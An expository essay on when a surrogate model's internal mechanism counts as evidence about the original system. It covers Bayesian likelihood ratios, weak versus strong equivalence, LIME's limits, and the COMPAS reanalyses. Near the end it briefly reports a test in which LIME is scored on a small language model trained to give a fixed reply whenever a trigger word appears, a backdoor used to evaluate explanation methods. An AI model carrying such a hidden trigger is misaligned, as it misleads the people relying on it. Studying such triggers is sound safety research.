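# When a surrogate model's mechanism is evidence about the original

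## What a surrogate is and what would make it evidence

Researchers often learn about one system by studying another. Engineers put scale models in wind tunnels, and pharmacologists give a drug to mice before they give it to people. In artificial intelligence, the system of interest may have billions of adjustable numbers, or a company may keep it closed, so researchers build or choose a simpler model that behaves like it and look inside that instead. The model they look inside is called the surrogate, and the system they want to make a claim about is called the original. An original can be a bank's credit-scoring program, a language model like those behind chatbots, or a person making choices in a psychology experiment.

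Researchers usually justify a surrogate by its output fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the original's on a stated set of inputs. If a surrogate gives the same verdict as the credit-scoring program on 97 of 100 past applicants, its fidelity on those applicants is 97%. This does not establish whether the two will agree on the next applicant, particularly one who is off-distribution, meaning unlike the first hundred.

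Researchers usually hope to learn the original's mechanism from the surrogate, meaning the internal steps that turn an input into an output and the causal relations between those steps. Povich reports in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* that philosophers roughly agree on a similar definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organized so that together they bring about, sustain or underlie some phenomenon. To find out whether one step causes another, researchers intervene by changing an input or an internal state and observing what changes downstream.

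Many surrogates and originals are neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of simple units, and each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are what its builders want.

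### Four claims about likeness

Someone who asserts that a surrogate "works like" the original may mean any of these:

1. The surrogate gives the same outputs.
2. It depends on the same inputs.
3. It takes the same internal steps.
4. It pursues the same goal.

When inputs are correlated, a surrogate can match the original's outputs while depending on different inputs. Suppose a bank's program decides by income and the surrogate decides by postcode. The bank's rich customers mostly live in rich postcodes, so the two decisions usually agree. If an applicant's postcode changes but their income doesn't, the surrogate's decision may change while the bank's stays the same. Two systems that agreed on every possible combination of inputs, including unusual ones, would have to depend on the same inputs, but they could still reach their outputs by different internal steps.

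Here, a system pursues a goal if it selects actions for the outcome they bring about and would select different actions if reaching that outcome required them. Two cleaning robots might both end each evening at the charging dock, one because it steers towards the dock and the other because it steers towards the warmest corner of the room, where the dock happens to stand. If the dock were moved to another corner, only the first robot would follow it. Two systems can share a goal without sharing steps, since one robot could find the dock with a map and another by radio signal. The claim about goals comes last because it is the strongest of the four, since it is a prediction about what the system will do in many situations that nobody has tried.

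### Two programs that return 5050

The gap between outputs and steps shows up in very small programs. Take two that add the whole numbers from 1 to n. One is a loop: it starts a running total at 0, adds 1, then 2, then 3, and stops after adding n. The other multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the product, using the identity

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

Both programs return 5050 for n = 100. They also agree for every other whole number, so an observer who saw only the answers could not tell which one was running.

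If we pause the loop after its fiftieth addition, when the running total is 1275, and add 10 to that total before letting it continue, the answer is 5060. The formula program has no running total to alter. Its only intermediate value is the product, 10,100, and adding 10 there raises the answer by 5, to 5055. A researcher who used the loop as a surrogate for the formula program would find a running total and describe it correctly, but would be wrong about the original.

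Interventions can also fail to distinguish different algorithms. A third program could loop downwards, adding 100 first, then 99, then 98. After fifty additions its total is 3775, but adding 10 at that point again gives a final total of 5060. To tell the two loops apart, the researcher has to read the running total as well as change it. Formal tests of whether two systems share an algorithm have the same problem on a larger scale.

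### When a result counts as evidence

One test applies to all such cases. A result is evidence for a shared mechanism only if it is more probable when the mechanisms match than when they differ. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the mechanisms match divided by the probability that they differ, before seeing the result. The posterior odds are the same ratio after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the mechanisms match, divided by its probability if they differ.

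Suppose a researcher starts with 1:1 odds that a surrogate's mechanism matches the original's, then finds that their outputs fit closely. Such a fit might have a probability of 0.95 if the mechanisms match. It may well have the same probability if they differ, because the researcher adjusted the surrogate until it fitted, and a flexible model can reach a good fit in many ways. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds don't change. Next, the researcher alters an internal state of the surrogate, notes the effect, and makes the corresponding change in the original. If the same effect has a probability of 0.8 when the mechanisms match and 0.1 when they differ, observing it raises the odds to 8:1. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that two successful results can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide.

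| Result | Probability if mechanisms match | Probability if they differ | Likelihood ratio | Odds, starting from 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs fit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1:1 |
| Intervention has the same effect | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 8:1 |
| Intervention has a different effect | 0.2 | 0.9 | about 0.22 | 2:9 |

Odds of 8:1 correspond to a probability of about 89%. A more sceptical researcher might start at 1:20 because many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The same success would raise those odds to only 8:20, or about 29%. Repeating the same intervention would not multiply the odds by 8 each time, because a rival mechanism that passed once would probably pass again.

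The figure of 0.1 also depends on a judgement, because the probability of the result given that "the mechanisms differ" is an average over all the rival mechanisms, weighted by how plausible each one is. If half the weight goes to a mechanism that passes the intervention test with probability 0.8, as the downward loop would if the upward loop were the surrogate, the average rises to 0.45 and the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to below 2. A researcher who has not thought of that rival will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

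Output fidelity can still be evidence about mechanism. A bad fit counts heavily against a shared mechanism, and a good fit can count in favour of one if the surrogate wasn't built to produce that fit. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for the input 6. A surrogate that returned its input would fit the first five cases perfectly and fail on the sixth. One that computed (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n would fit all six and predict 727 for the input 7. That success rules out many rivals, but not a program that ends by adding 2n − n instead of n, which returns identical answers through an extra step.

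Buller states the requirement without probabilities, saying that data bear on a choice among competing theories only if they discriminate among them. Buller concedes having no argument for this, and contrasts it with accounts on which a correct prediction can support a theory considered by itself. The odds formula supplies much of the missing argument, because a result that all the rivals predict equally well cannot shift the odds between them.

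### Weak and strong equivalence

Philosophers of psychology encountered this problem in the 1960s, when programs had begun to imitate some human behaviour. Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968) distinguished weak from strong equivalence between a program and a person. The distinction soon drew a published exchange, which included Rosenberg and Mackintosh's *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1974). Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Buller's definition of strong equivalence adds two conditions. Each intermediate state of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever the first procedure moves from one state to another, the second must move between the corresponding states. The loop and the formula are weakly but not strongly equivalent, because the loop's dozens of running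 totals cannot be matched one-to-one with the formula's single product.

The definition is permissive enough that the upward and downward loops seem to satisfy it, since one can pair their first totals, their second totals and so on, although the numbers differ. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) gives a stricter version, following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In this version, strongly equivalent systems share the input-output mapping, the algorithm, and the basic operations that make up the algorithm. Dawson's example of weak equivalence is ELIZA, a 1966 program that fitted users' sentences into templates and turned them into replies in the style of a psychotherapist. Some users were hard to convince that they were not talking to a human being, but its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, did not intend it as a model of how people understand language.

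The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who came up with the example of the computer that returns 126, thought the stronger standard unnecessary. He held that both descriptions of the computer should count as genuine explanations of its behaviour because they agree on all the evidence. Buller answers that the two descriptions make incompatible claims about which states the computer passes through, so at most one is true. Fodor argued that a mapping alone explains little. As Green recounts it, he pointed out that one could "explain" how people answer questions by postulating a function that pairs every question with its answer. Predictive success alone is an equally weak standard. Pylyshyn (1998), in *What is Cognitive Science?*, observes that we can already predict how fast people accelerate when they fall off a building, but nobody considers that prediction psychology.

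*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) gives the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply. Sliding one along the other adds two lengths, and because log(ab) = log a + log b, the combined length marks the product. The sticks reproduce a human skill, but most people do not multiply by adding logarithms. Craver calls a model "how-possibly" if it describes parts that could produce the behaviour, and "how-actually" if it describes the parts that do. A surrogate's mechanism starts out as a how-possibly model of the original.

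In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The electrical behaviour of many kinds of neuron can be derived from these equations, but by Craver's account Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they did not explain the impulse. Craver thinks the difference between predicting and explaining matters in practice, because a model of the actual mechanism lets its user work out what would happen if conditions changed or a part failed, whereas a summary of past behaviour covers little beyond the conditions it summarizes. A model that does not describe the actual mechanism can still predict well, and some philosophers defend models they know to be false because they are useful.

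The same confusion has recurred with language models. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) found that researchers who simulate societies with language models as the members often judge the simulations by whether human readers find the output believable. That tests whether the simulation can produce the behaviour, but doesn't show how a real society produces it. Zhao and colleagues contrast this test with David Kaplan and Craver's requirement that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to components of the target mechanism, and that the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those components. A surrogate's mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which its internal steps meet this requirement.

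### The charge of fallacy

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) put the complaint in terms of logic by rewriting statements from cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that compares neural networks with brains, as formal arguments. A common argument is that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do; this model correlates; therefore it does what humans do. The form is valid, but Guest and Martin propose that nobody explicitly believes the first premise. Scientists can instead defend its converse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. But inferring from the correlation that the model does what humans do then affirms the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it must have rained.

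Guest and Martin also find that researchers apply the rule in only one direction. When an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda leads a network to label it a gibbon, researchers rarely withdraw the claim that the network resembles human vision; they propose to train the network differently instead.

The reasoning is fallacious because very different mechanisms can carry out the same mapping from inputs to outputs, a principle called multiple realizability. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both clocks show the time, but opening one wouldn't reveal how the other works.

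This is right as a point about deduction, but most empirical confirmation has the same form: a theory predicts a result, the result occurs, and confidence in the theory rises. Whether it should rise depends on how probable the result would have been if the theory were false. A wet street is decent evidence of rain in a town that never washes its streets. The inference from fit to mechanism is weak because of multiple realizability. Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so a good fit is probable even if the surrogate's mechanism differs from the original's. Guest and Martin don't rule out the inference either. They conclude that one cannot safely draw parallels between mechanisms "without further constraints".

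### Constraints that thin out the rivals

Such constraints are the usual reply to this worry. There are indefinitely many ways to compute any computable function, but a given brain or machine can run only some of them, and fewer still in the time it actually takes. Pylyshyn, in *Computation and cognition* (1980), described the problem as one of "degrees of freedom", because a theorist who can adjust a model at will after seeing the data can fit almost anything. Pylyshyn proposed validating the algorithm and the functional architecture independently. The functional architecture is the set of fixed basic operations that run the algorithm, and an operation belongs to it only if a person's goals and beliefs cannot influence that operation. If the surrogate's own mechanism survives a constraint, each rival that the constraint removes improves the prior odds of a match. Removing a rival that would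 have passed the intervention test also raises the likelihood ratio.

In a memory experiment published in 1966, Saul Sternberg used response times to distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answers. Volunteers saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to decide whether it had been on the list. An exhaustive search compares the digit with every item, while a self-terminating search stops at the first match. For a list of n items, the exhaustive search always makes n comparisons. The self-terminating search also makes n if the digit is absent, but only (n + 1)/2 on average if it is present, so its "yes" times should climb half as steeply with list length as its "no" times. Dawson reports that the response times fitted the exhaustive search, and Buller adds that the digit's position in the list made no difference. Buller also takes the result as a warning against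 assuming that the brain uses the most efficient procedure available.

Using timing to tell algorithms apart also requires assumptions, because an algorithm has no duration until a physical system runs it. On an ordinary computer, the adding loop takes roughly ten times as long for n = 1000 as for n = 100, while the formula takes about the same time for both. But a programmer could add a delay that makes the formula slower as n grows. Buller argues that response times can favour one algorithm over another only if each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain process. He concludes that we have to study mental computation and the brain together.

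Errors also narrow the range of possible models, though Dawson and Buller appear to disagree about this. Dawson counts mistakes as evidence about internal processing. Buller objects that rival models which match all of a person's outputs will also match the mistakes. That objection holds for models that match every output, but in practice models usually match a much coarser record, often only the share of correct answers. Craver notes that a richer description of the behaviour leaves fewer possible models of it. A slide rule goes wrong in the last digits, where the scale is hard to read, while a person is more likely to forget a carry, so a record of wrong answers would distinguish the two even though a count of right ones might not.

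Constraints on architecture also matter for neural networks. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that when scientists fit a network to natural data, an off-the-shelf design gives only weak grounds for thinking that the network's internal states track structure in the world, however well it predicts. A design that encodes prior knowledge of the subject gives better grounds. Kieval's example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design pushes its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as distances in space must. Kieval calls the resulting warrant defeasible, and it can be no better than the theory that went into the design.

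If researchers have the weights of an artificial original, they can change an activation in the surrogate, record the result, and make the matching change in the original. Psychologists mostly lack this option. The change to the original is necessary because the result of intervening on the surrogate alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. For example, adding 10 to the loop's running total yields 5060 whichever program the original is.

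## LIME: a linear model fitted around one decision

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a small surrogate around a single decision. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any classifier, because it uses only the inputs and outputs and not the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoning that a classifier may be too complicated for a readable model to imitate everywhere but simple enough to imitate near one input.

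Suppose the original reads a film review and returns a probability of 0.9 that the review is positive. To find out which words were responsible, LIME goes through these steps:

1. List the review's distinct words and put a 1 beside each to mark it as present.
2. Make several thousand altered copies, deleting a random selection of words from each and changing their 1s to 0s.
3. Send every copy to the original and record the probability it returns.
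4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the full review.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the 1s and 0s, using only a handful of the words.
6. Read off the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the word's presence tended to raise the probability.

For photographs, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and LIME greys them out instead of deleting them.

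Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input to explain and f is the original, so f(x) is the probability it returns. G is the set of permitted surrogates and g is one of them. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The explanation ξ(x) is whichever surrogate makes the sum smallest. In the linear version,

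L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,  where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a copy's list of 1s and 0s. The weight πₓ(z) falls as the distance D between the copy and x grows, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly. Ω is zero for a surrogate that uses at most K words and infinite for any other. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME selects K words with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

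Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on decisions where they knew which words the classifier had used. They trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that no decision used more than ten words, then used LIME to pick ten words for each decision. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the classifier used.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues also knew beforehand what the classifier relied on. They deliberately trained a bad one to find out whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

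The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

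So the explanations probably helped people find a flaw, although nearly half had already suspected snow. We can't tell how much of the change was due to LIME, because no comparison group saw the photographs a second time without explanations, or with patches chosen by another method.

The experimenters learned nothing about the classifier from LIME that they hadn't arranged in advance. The patches also show only where in the picture something mattered, not whether the classifier responded to snow or to anything pale near the bottom. A photograph of a husky on white sand would test that better. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

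### Two rules with the same slopes

A linear surrogate can find the right inputs and still leave open how the original combines them. Suppose one classifier answers 1 only if two words are both present (AND), and another answers 1 if at least one of them is present (OR). Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 or 0 according to whether each word is there. If the four possible inputs have equal weight, the best linear fits are

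AND: −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

OR: 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

Each slope is the average output with the word present minus the average with it absent. For AND that is 0.5 − 0, and for OR it is 1 − 0.5.

| Words present | AND | Fit to AND | OR | Fit to OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

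Each fit misses by 0.25 on every input, so its squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared deviations of the outputs from their mean add up to 0.75, so each fit explains two thirds of the variance. The slopes and the quality of fit are therefore the same for both rules. Only the intercept differs, and LIME's users normally look at the words with the largest coefficients.

In algebra, AND is x₁x₂, while OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The product x₁x₂ has opposite signs in the two rules, and a sum of separate word effects has no term for it. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) criticizes LIME and two similar methods more generally for leaving out such interactions. In one case, the methods disagreed even about whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction.

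LIME's closeness weights change these numbers, but the fitted model is still additive. Suppose the review contains both words and each deletion halves a copy's weight. The slopes become 2/3 each for AND and 1/3 each for OR, but slopes of 1/3 don't show that the rule is OR. A classifier that returns 1 if both words are present and 0.5 otherwise also gets slopes of 1/3 and gives the same answer as OR on the full review, even though it combines the words as AND does.

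LIME also gives AND and OR rules equal slopes in longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of altered copies grows. For a long document and a wide kernel, their formula gives each word in a two-word AND rule a coefficient of about 0.5, and every irrelevant word a coefficient near zero. They also proved that the explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations. An OR rule is the sum of two single-word rules minus the AND rule. Each single-word rule gives its word a coefficient of 1, so under OR each word gets 1 minus 0.5, or about 0.5. Mardaoui and Garreau count it in LIME's favour that the words a rule uses get large coefficients, which is reasonable if the aim is to find those words.

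Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, tested explanation methods on neural networks they had built by hand to follow known rules. They compared each method's scores with the credit each input should receive. LIME with an ordinary linear surrogate had no error on a network that computed a weighted sum. On networks that computed AND and OR of ten inputs, its mean squared error was 0.064 for both. DeepLIFT, a method that works backwards through the network's layers, had no error on either.

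The query results often contain the information that the surrogate leaves out. With two words, four queries are enough to determine the whole rule. A surrogate with a term for the product could represent that rule exactly, and so could a small decision tree, which Ribeiro and colleagues' definition of G allows. With 30 words there are more than a billion possible copies, so in practice someone has to decide which interactions to look for.

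### What the coefficients estimate

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) examined what LIME reports when the original model is linear, which should be the easiest case. They analysed a version of LIME for tables of numbers. This version divides each column's range into four boxes that hold equal shares of the data, then replaces each sampled number with 1 if it falls in the same box as the value being explained and 0 otherwise.

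With enough samples, LIME's coefficient for a column approaches the original's slope for that column times a multiplier. The multiplier is the column's weighted average among samples inside the box minus its weighted average among samples outside. If the original ignores a column, its slope for that column is zero and so is LIME's coefficient, which helps identify which inputs matter.

The sizes of the coefficients are less reliable, because the multiplier depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg took the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ and added eight columns that it didn't use. At a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for the first column and −4.1 for the second, although the original depends on both equally. At a width of 0.53 the second coefficient vanished, and drawing more samples would not change that. A coefficient can vanish when samples lie on both sides of the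 box, because their average may equal the average inside it.

They also proved that, in general, the surrogate's prediction is wrong at the input it is meant to explain. Their follow-up on LIME's default settings, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), confirms that LIME ignores columns that a linear original doesn't use. It also reports misleading artefacts when the original divides its inputs into regions, as decision trees do.

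If the kernel is very wide, one linear model has to fit the original's behaviour everywhere, and if it is very narrow, there is almost nothing to fit except the unaltered input. Between these extremes, the sign of a coefficient can change with the width. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose it.

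### Different answers on different runs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same decision can produce different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured it with a classifier that labelled breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 altered copies per run, and asked for the five most important measurements. Only three appeared consistently, and their order varied.

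The results were much worse for a recurrent neural network (one that reads its inputs in sequence) trained to predict sepsis from hospital records. Each patient's record supplied 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, or 600 inputs. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 20 times on each of two patients and compared the selected inputs by their Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was between 0.17 and 0.37. Two lists of five inputs that share only two have an index of 0.25.

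Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to the random copies and to the Lasso, which can select a different input after a small change in the data. To fix this, they keep adding copies until a statistical test indicates that a rerun would probably make the same next selection. With up to 100,000 copies, the indices for the two patients rose to between 0.78 and 1.

An explanation must be stable across runs to reflect the original model rather than the random draw. But stability isn't sufficient. With the four inputs equally weighted, LIME would give AND the same slopes as OR on every run, and the vanished coefficient at width 0.53 is stable too.

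### Recent evaluations

Altered inputs can be unlike real ones, so a classifier may behave differently on them. For instance, deleting words leaves broken text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports more stable explanations when a language model writes fluent replacements.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) examines how much the choice of altered inputs matters. The original model was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, trained on six columns of US census data. Burger explained 250 of its decisions twice, once with LIME's own sampling and once with samples drawn from the 150 most similar real records. The column with the largest coefficient differed between the two methods in 90% of cases. A separate check flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records. LIME's surrogate also predicted the original's outputs for nearby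 real people less accurately than the other surrogate did, with a mean squared error of 0.017 against 0.006. Burger cautions that the two methods differ in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate a cause.

In a more controlled comparison in the same study, Burger shuffled the columns of the realistic samples, which broke the relations between them but kept each column's values. The top column then changed in 16% to 20% of cases, yet the surrogates' errors stayed almost the same, between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Even a fresh draw of realistic samples changed the top column in 8% of cases. Several sets of coefficients thus fitted the original about equally well, and a good fit gave little reason to prefer one to another.

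Average fit can also hide errors where they matter most. In another experiment, Burger fitted simple surrogates, without LIME's closeness weights, around each of 50 points near a neural network's decision boundary. The mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the points. Only 4.3% of the samples fell in that inner region, so errors there barely affected the average.

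*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compares LIME with KernelSHAP, which estimates each input's contribution by replacing different combinations of inputs with values from other records. Patel used both methods to explain a random forest's decisions about 120 people, then repeated the process after rounding everyone's age to one of a few values. Across reruns, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. In four of the six rounding schemes, rounding changed LIME's coefficient for age no more than rerunning LIME on the unrounded data did. The surrogate's local fit hardly changed, even where its coefficients did.

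Lee and colleagues also tried LIME on a small language model they had trained to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared. On a scale where 1 means all the credit went to the trigger, LIME scored 0.37 for the more reliable of two versions, while deleting parts of the prompt in turn scored 1.

### Which of the four claims LIME can support

LIME can support the second claim, that the original depends on certain inputs, for one decision and the region around it. It does this by changing the original's inputs and observing its decisions. In the example of the bank that decides by income, LIME would change the postcode alone, and the decision would stay the same.

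This also means that realistic samples are not always better. If the samples keep the correlation between income and postcode, they may not show which of the two the program uses. Only unusual applicants, such as one with a low income in a rich postcode, can show that. A user who needs to know should therefore repeat LIME with more samples and several kernel widths, then vary the top-ranked input directly in the original and check whether its output changes.

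The first claim, that the surrogate gives the same outputs as the original model, should be measured separately for each explanation, both at the explained input and near it.

LIME can't support the third claim, about internal steps, even when it works perfectly. It receives only the original's outputs, so two programs that answer every query identically, such as the loop and the formula that both return 5050, get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The likelihood ratio between any two such programs is exactly 1. The linear version can also fail to separate programs that give different answers, such as AND and OR. Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining black boxes because the explanation may not be faithful to what the original computes. Her objection is especially strong if someone reads LIME's coefficients as a description of the original's internal steps.

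The fourth claim, about goals, is even harder to support with LIME, because LIME examines one decision at a time. It might show that a cleaning robot's last turn depended on the sight of the charging dock. That result would fit a robot that was steering towards the dock, but it would also fit one that turns left whenever it sees something white.

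## COMPAS: a simple model of a secret risk score

LIME has to run the original on thousands of made-up inputs. People who study a commercial product from outside often have only a list of past inputs and outputs, and some of the inputs may be missing. Everyone who tried to work out how COMPAS scores criminal defendants was in this position. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. Its general score rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The company behind it, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret.

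In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated whether the scores were biased against black defendants. Its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. For 6,172 defendants they fitted a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The model predicted whether a defendant scored "low" (1 to 4) or higher (5 to 10). The inputs were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

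The coefficient for being black rather than white was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. Since e^0.477 is about 1.61, the regression gives black defendants 61% higher odds of a medium or high score. ProPublica reported that they were "45 percent more likely" to get one, but that figure is for the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, facing a felony charge, who did not reoffend. His estimated chance of a medium or high score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. With five prior offences, the chances rise to 45% and 57%, so he is only 26% more likely to get such a score if he is black.

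### Scores, errors and the formula

Readers could take these results to support any of three claims: that scores differ by race, that error rates differ by race, or that the formula uses race.

White defendants' scores clustered at the low end, while black defendants' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. In the regression, a gap remained between black and white defendants who were similar on the other inputs.

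The error rates differed too. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among defendants who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe objected, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, that this comparison ignored different base rates of reoffending. By ProPublica's own counts, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. A score that reflects such a difference will usually rate a larger share of the group with the higher base rate as risky, including a larger share of those who don't reoffend. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, report that a model based on age alone is as "unfair" as COMPAS by this measure. Unequal error rates may be a good reason to object to a score,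 but they don't show that race is in the formula.

Only the third claim is about how COMPAS works. Race is probably not a direct input, since ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news story that accompanied the analysis, notes that none of the 137 questions is about race. Northpointe told the reporters that the formula includes education and employment, so it could still give black defendants higher scores through those. The regression could hardly be a reconstruction of the formula, because the regression's inputs include whether the defendant later reoffended, which nobody knew at the time of scoring.

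### A curve in age

Rudin and colleagues argued that a race coefficient like ProPublica's could appear even if COMPAS ignored race, because the regression assumed the wrong relationship between age and the score. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violent-crime score as a weighted sum. Age and age at first arrest lower the score, and several subscales, which summarize answers about topics such as past violence, raise it. On that description, the score should fall in a straight line as age rises, if everything else stays at its minimum.

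To isolate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score (the number COMPAS converts to a 1-to-10 scale) at each age. They assumed that the formula is a sum of terms and that only the two age terms can lower a score. They also assumed that, at most ages, the data include someone on a first arrest with the lowest possible value on every subscale. That person's score would depend only on age, so the lowest scores would show the effect of age.

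The resulting line was bent, with the general score falling by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, 0.033 a year up to about 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Northpointe replied that the guide's equation was an "informal" description that left out transformations of the variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this reply as support for their curve, which seems fair.

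ProPublica's regression grouped people as under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45. It did not assume a straight line either, although Rudin and colleagues' 2018 preprint of the first article said it did. On the reconstructed curve, the raw score falls by almost 0.9 between ages 25 and 45, but the regression treated everyone in that group as the same age.

An invented example shows how this can produce a race effect. Suppose a formula uses only age and gives 6 points to people aged 26 and 2 points to people aged 44. Suppose also that group A is younger than group B.

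| Age | Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| 44 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Average score | | 5 | 3 |

A regression that puts both ages in one band treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old the same. If group membership is also an input, the regression will add 2 points for being in group A, even though the original model doesn't use group membership. With exact ages, the group coefficient would be zero. Checking output fidelity won't reveal this error, because including group membership improves the banded regression's predictions, reducing the mean squared error from 4 to 3.

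Race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the Broward data, so a sizeable race coefficient was likely whether or not the formula used race. The coefficient is therefore weak evidence about whether it did, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1. These correlations don't establish how much of the 0.477 came from the age bands. Some of it may reflect employment, education or other inputs that differ between the groups.

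Rudin and colleagues also tested more directly whether COMPAS depends on race. They subtracted their age curve from the raw scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, including race reduced the typical error of the linear model from 0.573 to 0.562 and that of a random forest from 0.533 to 0.524. The other two models improved about as little. They hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

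But a variable with a fairly large effect can improve accuracy only slightly. A yes-or-no variable that divides the sample in half and is unrelated to the other inputs would have to shift the raw score by about 0.22 to reduce the error from 0.573 to 0.562. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the score falls by that much between ages 20 and 24. So the test shows that models without race can fit almost as well as models with it, but not that black and white defendants with the same age and record get nearly the same score.

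Missing inputs also limit the reanalysis. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Outsiders could not be sure how many inputs there were. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* gives six as the number of inputs to the risk assessment, while Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the violent-crime score alone. Perhaps the company counts each subscale as one input.

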